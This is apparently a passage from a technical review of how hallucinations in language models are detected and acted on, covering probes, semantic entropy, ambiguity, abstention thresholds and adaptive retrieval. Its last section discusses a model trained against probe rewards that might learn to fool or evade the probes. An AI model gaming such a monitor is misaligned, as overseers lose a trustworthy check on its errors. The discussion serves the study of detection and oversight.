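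### Certain errors about facts the model knows

An associated error can still come from missing knowledge, because the model may never have learned the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that missing knowledge can't explain. They took questions that a model had answered correctly on all six attempts, the same test of knowledge used in the group's 2024 study. They then added a new introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly.

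One study measured a model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the cutoff for certainty was the value that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

That range alone is weak evidence, since any imperfect threshold counts some wrong answers as certain. For the base version of Mistral 7B, an answer counted as certain if its first token had a probability above just 0.5. The instruction-tuned version gives clearer evidence, because about 20% of its wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. Increasing Gemma 2's size from 9 billion to 27 billion parameters left its certainty on wrong answers unchanged or slightly higher.

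Errors that recur are better evidence. The researchers compared the errors a model made with certainty under two different introductions, dividing the number of errors in both sets by the number in either. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, with certainty measured by probability, this overlap was 27%, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. The model was therefore certain and wrong about many of the same questions under both introductions.

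*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search with more ordinary prompts. In one case, an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" changed Llama's answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The three models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions whose answers they knew. On average, they made 9% to 43% of these errors with certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

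*HACK* also checks whether the six-attempt test identifies known facts. The researchers computed the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers and added it to the output of 48 attention heads. On trivia, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors about known facts and 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The gap supports the test's labels, since this steering supplies no outside facts. But most errors about known facts remained, so a failed correction doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

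The researchers then trained a linear probe on the layer 15 hidden state at the answer's last token to separate errors about known facts from correct answers. When they trained it on one type of prompt and tested it on another, it scored within five points of a probe trained on the test type. The signal therefore doesn't depend much on the wording that caused the error.

By the test's definition, the model knew every one of these facts, so the signal doesn't measure ignorance either. The probe may instead detect facts that the model sometimes gets wrong. Such facts can still pass the six-attempt test, and these are the ones it is most likely to get wrong under a new prompt. Some of the transfer could also come from repeated questions. Different prompt types shared 29% to 47% of their errors, so if the researchers split each set independently, the probe was trained on some of the test questions.

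These probes seem to contradict Cheang and colleagues, who found that errors produced by recall look like correct answers. Reading the hidden state at different times may explain much of the disagreement. Before the answer, the hidden state may show only that the model is recalling something about Obama. Once the model has written "Chicago", it can also reflect how well Chicago fits the question. The errors also differ. *HACK* includes only errors where the model can produce the right answer under another prompt, whereas a model that makes an associated error may not know the right answer at all.

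The two studies agree that hidden states reveal somewhat more about confident errors than the model's certainty does. In *HACK*, methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on errors in general but poorly on confident ones, while ordinary probes did almost as well on confident errors as on others. This comparison is partly circular, since the researchers had selected the confident errors for high certainty. They also trained a probe on a set of examples that was 65% confident errors, and it beat existing general-purpose methods on such errors by 1% to 5%.

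A model's hidden states may not encode ignorance as a single quantity. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports several distinct directions that predict whether an answer is correct, each tied to a particular dataset or type of knowledge. This is consistent with how poorly many probes transfer between tasks.

### Errors hidden from the model's own probabilities

If a model treats a falsehood as true every time, it is unclear whether any calculation on its probabilities could expose the error. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that an important part of a model's error is invisible to such calculations. The argument compares the model's probabilities $p_M$ with those of a stronger model, $p_O$, called the oracle. For each possible next token $x$, the disagreement is

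$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$$

Averaged over tokens drawn from the model, $\delta$ equals $\text{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_O)$. The average of its square then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \underbrace{\text{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_O)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}}$$

The formula for the first part includes the model's entropy. Chakrabarti concludes that no component of the risk can be read from the model, so detectors that use only $p_M$, such as semantic entropy, cannot detect it.

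That conclusion doesn't hold as stated, because the variance expands to

$$\text{Var}[\delta] = \text{Var}[\ln p_M] + \text{Var}[\ln p_O] - 2\,\text{Cov}(\ln p_M, \ln p_O)$$

and the first term depends on the model alone. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the oracle gives each 0.5. The last two terms are then zero, and the whole risk of 0.31 comes from the model's own probabilities.

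The model's probabilities don't determine the risk, because without the oracle nobody would know that those two terms were zero. They also don't determine the bias or whether an answer is true, but a detector only needs a signal that tends to rise when the model is wrong. Chakrabarti's measurements show the model's entropy and the risk rising together at the first false claim. The entropy then halves within one token, while the risk takes three to five tokens to halve.

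It is true, more narrowly, that no function of a model's probabilities can distinguish a true answer from a false one when those probabilities are identical in both cases. This limit applies to one prompt at a time. Rewording the prompt produces new probabilities, and the errors in *HACK* disappear under another wording. The limit also doesn't apply to hidden states, which contain more than the next token's probabilities, although Chakrabarti counts EigenScore, which uses hidden states, among the blind detectors.

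If the model confidently gives the same false answer under every wording, detecting the error requires outside information, such as labelled examples, a web search or another model. A stronger model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake, because $\delta$ is also close to zero when both models are equally confident in the same false answer.

Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy directly, on long answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A version of Claude with web search checked each claim. Chakrabarti compared the first claim in each run of consecutive unsupported claims with the rest of the run. Average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims (0.167 versus 0.255 for the largest model), and there were almost four times as many later claims as first ones.

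This result shows that the signal weakens as false claims accumulate, but not that the detector fails. A detector has to separate false claims from true ones, and this comparison includes only false ones. If entropy falls equally for true claims at the same points in the text, the AUROC won't change. Chakrabarti acknowledges that detectors still need to be tested head-to-head on these later claims.

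### What changes with model size

Chakrabarti concludes from the same kind of data that larger models are less reliable. On biographies, Qwen3 1.7B began with an estimated 90.1% of its claims unsupported, and that rate rose by a relative 5.8% over the response. Qwen3 32B began at 13.8%, and its rate rose by a relative 229.6%.

Comparing relative increases exaggerates the difference, because a rate that starts at 90.1% can't rise by more than 11% of itself. The smaller model's rate of unsupported claims rose by about 5 percentage points, to about 95%, while the larger model's rose by about 32, to about 45%. That difference is still large, but the larger model remained far more accurate. The result is better evidence that accuracy on the first few claims is a poor guide to accuracy in the rest of a long answer, especially for large models.

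Unsupported claims also clustered more in the larger models. With 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times with 8 billion. The same ceiling limits how high the smallest model's ratio could go, since its claims were unsupported 74% of the time even after a supported one, compared with 29% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

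In another experiment, Chakrabarti used the oracle during generation to make tokens less likely when the two models' disagreement about them was far from its average. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% across six models, which shows that disagreement with a stronger model contains useful information about errors. But the method also lets the oracle influence every affected choice of token, so some of the gain may come from the oracle's better knowledge.

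### Negated sentences

A probe may learn to recognise familiar combinations of words instead of truth. *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) found that probes trained to recognise true statements fail on negated sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines whether directions for truth stay consistent under logical transformations of statements.

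Suppose, for example, that a probe is trained only on affirmative sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France" (true) and "Rome is the capital of France" (false). It could separate the true sentences from the false ones perfectly by how strongly the city is connected to the country. Adding "not" reverses which sentence is true but doesn't change that connection, so a probe that relied on it would wrongly score "Paris is not the capital of France" above "Rome is not the capital of France".

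Let $a$ be 1 for a familiar pair and −1 for an unfamiliar one, and let $s$ be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In these examples, a sentence is true when $a \times s = 1$. A linear probe can only compare a weighted sum, $w_1 a + w_2 s + b$, with a threshold, and no choice of weights separates the two true combinations from the two false ones. The probe can succeed only if the model has already computed something like the product $a \times s$ and stored it in the hidden state.

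Good results on both affirmative and negated sentences are therefore evidence of a signal closer to truth. Failure is harder to interpret, because training a probe only on affirmative sentences doesn't favor that signal over familiarity, even if the hidden state contains both. Including negated sentences in the training data removes this shortcut, though it may leave others. Like correct answers, the associated errors are also familiar, so the two failures may have the same cause.

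### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question can set off a detector even when the model has all the relevant knowledge. Suppose a model knows that Spain won the 2023 World Cup in women's football, South Africa in men's rugby and Australia in men's cricket. If it is asked only who won the World Cup in 2023, it might name Spain in four of ten samples, South Africa in three and Australia in three. The semantic entropy would be 1.09 nats, higher than the 0.90 nats for a model that is guessing and splits its ten samples 6, 3 and 1 among three answers.

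Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, tried to separate the two causes from inside the model. Their setting is in-context learning, where the prompt shows a few solved examples and the model has to infer the task from them. They start from a standard way of splitting the entropy of an answer $y$ to a query $x$, given examples $D$ and a possible task $\phi$:

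$$H[p(y \mid x, D)] = \underbrace{I(y; \phi \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[H(p(y \mid x, \phi))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and would remain even if the model had identified the task. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own limits. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. That entropy is entirely aleatoric if the model puts all its probability on one task that allows both answers, and entirely epistemic if it splits its probability between two tasks that each allow only one, different answer.

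To estimate the aleatoric part, Chung and colleagues first find the 20 attention heads that do most to convey the task. They shuffle the labels in the examples, restore one head's normal output at a time, and measure how much this changes the probability of the answer. For a new prompt, they add up those heads' outputs at the last token and treat the sum, which they call a self-function vector, as the model's summary of the task. They add this vector to the hidden state a third of the way through the network, and the entropy of the new prediction is their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting this estimate from the original entropy gives the epistemic part.

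They use one vector per prompt, although the formula averages over many possible tasks. The estimated epistemic part can therefore be negative, even though the true value of $I$ never is.

To test the method, they built multiple-choice questions from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They increased ambiguity by flipping the labels of more and more examples, and put more strain on the model by rewording the query and inserting special characters. A good measure of ambiguity should rise with the flipped labels and ignore the distorted queries. The table compares the correlations for their measure with those for the ordinary entropy of the answer:

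| Model | Flipped labels: self-function vector | Flipped labels: ordinary entropy | Distorted queries: self-function vector | Distorted queries: ordinary entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.167 | 0.177 | 0.148 | 0.213 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.798 | 0.734 | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.751 | 0.737 | 0.289 | 0.295 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.657 | 0.546 | −0.021 | −0.039 |

The method worked best on Llama 2 70B, but ordinary entropy did nearly as well there. On Qwen, the new measure responded to distorted queries almost as much as ordinary entropy did, so it barely separated the two causes.

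According to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026), which reported on the paper before its oral presentation at ACL 2026, the method can distinguish ambiguous questions from gaps in the model's knowledge. The experiments test something narrower. None of them compares facts the model has learned with facts it hasn't, and a model that knows an answer may still have trouble with inserted symbols. The formula also misclassifies the uncertainty in the World Cup question. If $\phi$ is the sport the user has in mind, each sport has one answer, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as epistemic even though the model knows all three winners.

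Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for ambiguity more directly. They paired ambiguous sentences with clear rewrites and computed the average difference between their hidden states. Adding this difference to a model's hidden states made the model more likely to call a sentence ambiguous. The effect was weak, but larger on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones.

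In one example, adding the direction led a model to call a question about the "current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous, although the word "current" makes clear who is meant. The direction can therefore change the model's judgement without making it more accurate. Nikas and colleagues got more reliable gains by fine-tuning models while penalising changes outside the ambiguity directions. This improved calibration and had little effect on accuracy.

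Asking the model whether the question is ambiguous may be simpler. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked, but don't reveal this by default. A system could therefore follow a high entropy score with a second prompt about ambiguity, though this requires another model call and the model's answer may be wrong.

### Which errors each signal can catch

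In this table, "probably" marks entries inferred from how the signal works. The last column covers features like those that misfired when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but gave the wrong paper.

| Case | Token probabilities | Agreement among samples | Probes on hidden states | Name-recognition features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about an unfamiliar subject | Usually catch it | Usually catches it | Usually catch it | Often catch it |
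| Familiar but wrong association | Miss it | Weak signal | Weak signal before the answer | Probably miss it |
| Certain error about a known fact | Miss it | Misses it unless the wording changes | Catch some | Probably miss it |
| Same confident error under every wording | Miss it | Misses it | Probably a weak signal | Probably miss it if the name is familiar |
| False statement containing "not" | Probably unreliable | Probably works if the samples contradict it | Unreliable without negated training examples | Probably miss it |
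| Ambiguous question about known facts | Probably raise a false alarm | Probably raises a false alarm | Depends on the training labels | Probably raise no alarm |

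## Can a score be trusted to trigger an action during inference?

A live system has to use a detector's score to decide whether to give the answer, decline, search for documents or pass the question to a stronger model. A good AUROC isn't enough to make that decision, because it doesn't reflect how common errors are.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only 30% of its flags are correct. If the questions get harder and 300 answers are wrong, the same detector's flags are correct 77% of the time:

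| | 50 wrong answers | 300 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 240 |
| Right answers flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 30% | 77% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.7% |

In the first case, a system that declines whenever the detector flags an answer withholds 95 correct answers to prevent 40 errors. That may be acceptable for medical advice but not for a trivia game. Searching is a milder response, because an unnecessary search takes time but usually doesn't make a correct answer wrong.

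### Risk and coverage

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its risk score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

The five answers in the AUROC example have confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and those at 0.7 and 0.3 are wrong. If the model gives only the two most confident answers, coverage is 40% and there are no errors. Adding the third raises the risk to 33%, adding the fourth lowers it to 25%, and giving all five raises it to 40%. With a perfect ranking, the model would make no errors up to 60% coverage.

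A developer can choose a target risk, such as 10%, and use labelled questions to find the threshold with the most coverage that meets it. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested how close such systems come to their targets on new questions. Their measure is the target calibration error:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\,|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha|\,\big]$$

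Here $\alpha$ is the target risk, which ranged from 5% to 30%, and $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ is the risk on the test questions. If the target risks are 5% and 10% but the test risks are 9% and 12%, the TCE over those two targets is 0.03.

The experiments tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and medical exam questions (MedicalQA). Each dataset had 1,000 questions, with 70% for training, 15% for setting the threshold and 15% for testing.

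Semantic entropy failed where models were confidently wrong. Many of Qwen3 4B's trivia answers had zero entropy, including some wrong ones. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so the error rate among them limits how low the risk can go. On BioASQ, entropy-based scores couldn't bring Ministral 8B's risk below 15% unless the model declined nearly every question.

Phillips and colleagues then added a correctness probe, a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the answer, and combined its score with the entropy. These are the results on trivia:

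| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, with probe | TCE, semantic entropy | TCE, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.863 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.057 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.796 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

With Qwen, the probe improved the ranking but made the system miss its targets by a wider margin. With Ministral, it worsened the ranking but brought the system closer to its targets. A better AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee a more reliable threshold.

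The researchers conclude that the combination generally helps, which holds best for scores that take little compute. When they added the probe to the answer's average log-probability, AUROC rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they added it to full semantic entropy, both AUROC and TCE got worse in 7 of the 12. With only 150 test questions per dataset, many of these differences could be noise. On MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly, every method missed its targets by an average of about 20 points or more.

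### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold can meet its target on 150 labelled questions by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin. For each possible threshold, they count the $n$ labelled answers the system would give and the $k$ of those that are wrong. They then compute an upper bound on the true risk. The simpler of their two bounds is

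$$B = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the accepted chance that the true risk is above the bound. They choose the threshold with the most coverage whose bound is within the target.

If 8 of 200 answers are wrong, the observed risk is 4%, but with $\gamma = 0.05$ the simple bound is 12.7%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities, is about 7.1%. The difference matters when labels are scarce, because certifying a 5% risk from a sample with no errors takes 600 labeled answers with the simple bound and 59 with the exact one.

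Trying more thresholds raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. The proof therefore assumes $K$ candidate thresholds fixed in advance and divides the accepted chance of failure among them. In their experiments, however, Dong and Shinnou try every score in the labelled data as a threshold without this correction, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their results.

They tested the method on seven models, using semantic entropy and 100 random splits of the data. With the exact bound and a 5% target, Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% of the trivia questions. For Qwen2.5 3B, they found no acceptable threshold in 34 of the splits, and in the rest the model answered only 24% of the questions. At a 10% target, Llama answered 94% and Qwen 52%.

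The measured risk was usually below the target. One exception was Vicuna 7B, where a threshold for the 5% target passed in only one of the 100 splits and the test risk was 5.7%. The guarantee allows this because splits with no passing threshold count as successes. The guarantee also covers only the errors that the labels record. In the trivia test, a program marked an answer right if it was similar enough to the reference, so a false answer with similar wording could be marked right.

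Conformal methods base their guarantee on ranks instead of a confidence bound. Suppose a developer has risk scores for 99 wrong answers and flags any new answer that scores at least as high as the tenth lowest. If a new wrong answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them, so it has a 90% chance of being flagged (ignoring ties). The guarantee does not limit how many right answers the detector will also flag.

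Both approaches assume exchangeability, meaning that the labelled and live questions are like draws from one shuffled pile. In the opening example, a system that withheld every flagged answer would have a risk of 1.2% when 50 answers are wrong, so a developer with enough labels could certify a 2% target. When 300 are wrong, the risk is 8.7%, although the detector still catches 80% of errors. The conformal guarantee of catching 90% of errors would still hold after this change, because it depends only on the scores of wrong answers. It would fail if wrong answers to the new questions were more confident. A new prompt can also invalidate either guarantee, because it can shift all the scores.

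*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested hallucination detection as the mix of question types changed. On average, the standard conformal method caught roughly the intended share of errors, but that share varied more than it did with a version that adapts to the type of question. Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies this with streams of 30,000 questions that switch between Natural Questions and TriviaQA. This approach requires feedback on the system's answers, which many services rarely get.

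### Searching when the model is unsure

Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the prompt. Searching only when the model seems unsure could save money and avoid distracting it with irrelevant text.

FLARE (2023) searches whenever the probability of a token falls below a threshold, then has the model rewrite the passage. DRAGIN (2024) also monitors token probabilities but ignores common words such as "the", and uses the model's attention to choose search terms. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) waits for a complete answer and searches if the answer's average negative log-probability per token exceeds a threshold. Raising this threshold reduces the number of searches but lowers the accuracy of the answers given without one.

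*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search, using Llama 3.1 8B, a keyword search of Wikipedia, and 500 questions from each of six datasets. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) used the same model and datasets to test routers that rely only on the question, not on the model's uncertainty. The table gives averages over the six datasets, calculated from the published scores. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

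| Method | Correct | Searches per question | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 32.8% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always search once | 38.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Router based on the question's complexity | 38.8% | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Search if any token's entropy is high | 39.3% | 0.82 | 1.8 |
| FLARE | 37.0% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| DRAGIN | 41.1% | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The entropy trigger was slightly more accurate than always searching and made 18% fewer searches, but it needed almost twice as many model calls. It beat the question-only router by half a point. Most of the reduction in searches came from TriviaQA, where it searched for 22% of the questions and got 65.0% right, compared with 61.0% for always searching. On four of the other five datasets, it searched at least 95% of the time.

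DRAGIN was the most accurate method in the table, but probably not because it detected gaps in the model's knowledge. Its AUROC for detecting them was between 0.46 and 0.58 on every dataset. Repeated searches, whatever triggers them, may help whenever a question combines several facts. The compute reported for some other methods looks too low. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report fewer than two model calls per question for a method that compares several sampled answers, so they seem to count all the samples as one call.

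Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested newer commercial models, which their access provider identified as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model first gave a provisional answer and stated its confidence. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again. The study used 500 questions from each of six datasets, with a small document collection for each dataset. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

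| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search if confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

The system retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than always searching but used 28.2% more tokens, because every question needed the first call. By these figures, it saves money only if a search costs more than about 1,600 tokens do, not counting the tokens in the passages.

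The gain in F1 may come largely from the two-call procedure itself rather than from choosing when to search. Sah and colleagues selected the thresholds on separate questions, and GPT-5.5's was 1.0, so the system searched unless the model reported complete certainty. It searched for 98.5% of GPT-5.5's questions, almost the same as always searching, yet F1 still rose by 0.016, the same as the average gain for all three models. Of the 18 comparisons with always searching, only three were statistically significant, and one of those favoured always searching.

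The Gemini results are better evidence for selective searching. Using Gemini's stated confidence to choose between its existing outputs from the "always" and "never" policies gave an F1 of 0.500 while searching for 63% of the questions, about the same F1 as always searching. Stated confidence can therefore reduce searches without lowering F1, at least for some models. Across all three models, however, it had an AUROC of only 0.628 for predicting which questions would benefit from a search.

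A model's choice not to search can indicate that its answer is reliable. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested a model that decided whether to search while solving maths problems. When it didn't search, it got 63.7% right, 19.5 points above the ordinary method's accuracy on the whole test. Some of that gap must reflect easier problems, since the model mostly searched on hard ones.

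A model still needs a detector after it searches. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), retrieved passages can be irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory, and standard uncertainty measures may not rise when the evidence conflicts with the model's answer. A system that searches when its uncertainty score is high may therefore need a separate check that the new answer matches the passages.

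### Delay and access

The choice of detector also depends on how long users can wait and what the model's provider makes available:

| Detector | Extra work | Earliest decision | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small calculation per token | Before the answer | Hidden states |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | During the answer | Token probabilities |
| One self-evaluation | One more call with a short reply | After the answer | Text |
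| Agreement among answers | Several full answers and a comparison | After the last sample | Text |

Self-evaluation adds a short delay after the answer is complete. Sampling takes far more compute, but a service could limit this by sampling only when a detector that needs less compute gives a borderline score.

Users of closed models often have only the last two options. Sah and colleagues could not get usable token probabilities from any of their three models. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, suggest either estimating token uncertainty from repeated samples or running the finished answer through a separate open model. They warn that the second method measures the open model's uncertainty, which may differ from the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer.

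Pesaranghader and Li work at CIBC, a Canadian bank, and illustrate their framework with a case study on extracting data from financial documents. For example, they propose having a person check a field such as an interest rate when repeated runs extract different values. The studies of thresholds and searches described above all use public benchmarks, so they don't show how often such systems fail with real users.

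### Training a model against a detector

A developer might use a detector's score as a reward to train a model to make fewer errors. But the model might learn to get good scores without becoming more accurate, which would also make the detector useless for monitoring.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Two probes monitored long answers, first finding factual claims and then estimating whether each was false. When they flagged a claim, the model was prompted separately to keep, retract or correct it. Two other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores became part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search provided the probes' training labels.

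The researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model in training. If the probes had read the hidden states of the model in training, it could have raised its reward by changing those states without improving the text. With a frozen copy, only a change in the text can affect the score. The model could still learn to write text that fools the probes, so the reward also required responses to be readable and on topic.

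The full system generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose one. After 360 training steps, it produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer errors in its first draft. Another 35 came from putting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

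The reward probes still seemed to work after training. They selected equally good corrections using either the original model's hidden states or the trained model's. The monitoring probes weren't part of the reward. Of the claims they flagged in the trained model's answers, 85% were false, and they caught 56% of all the false claims. Prasad and colleagues don't report the same figures for the original model, so it is unclear whether training weakened the monitoring. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic mistakes in its labels could affect both the training and the test.

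Using probes instead of Gemini for the reward cut the estimated cost of the first 300 steps from about $344,000 to $3,800. This saving gives developers a strong reason to train against probes. But the experiment covers one model and a short training run, and the researchers acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training.
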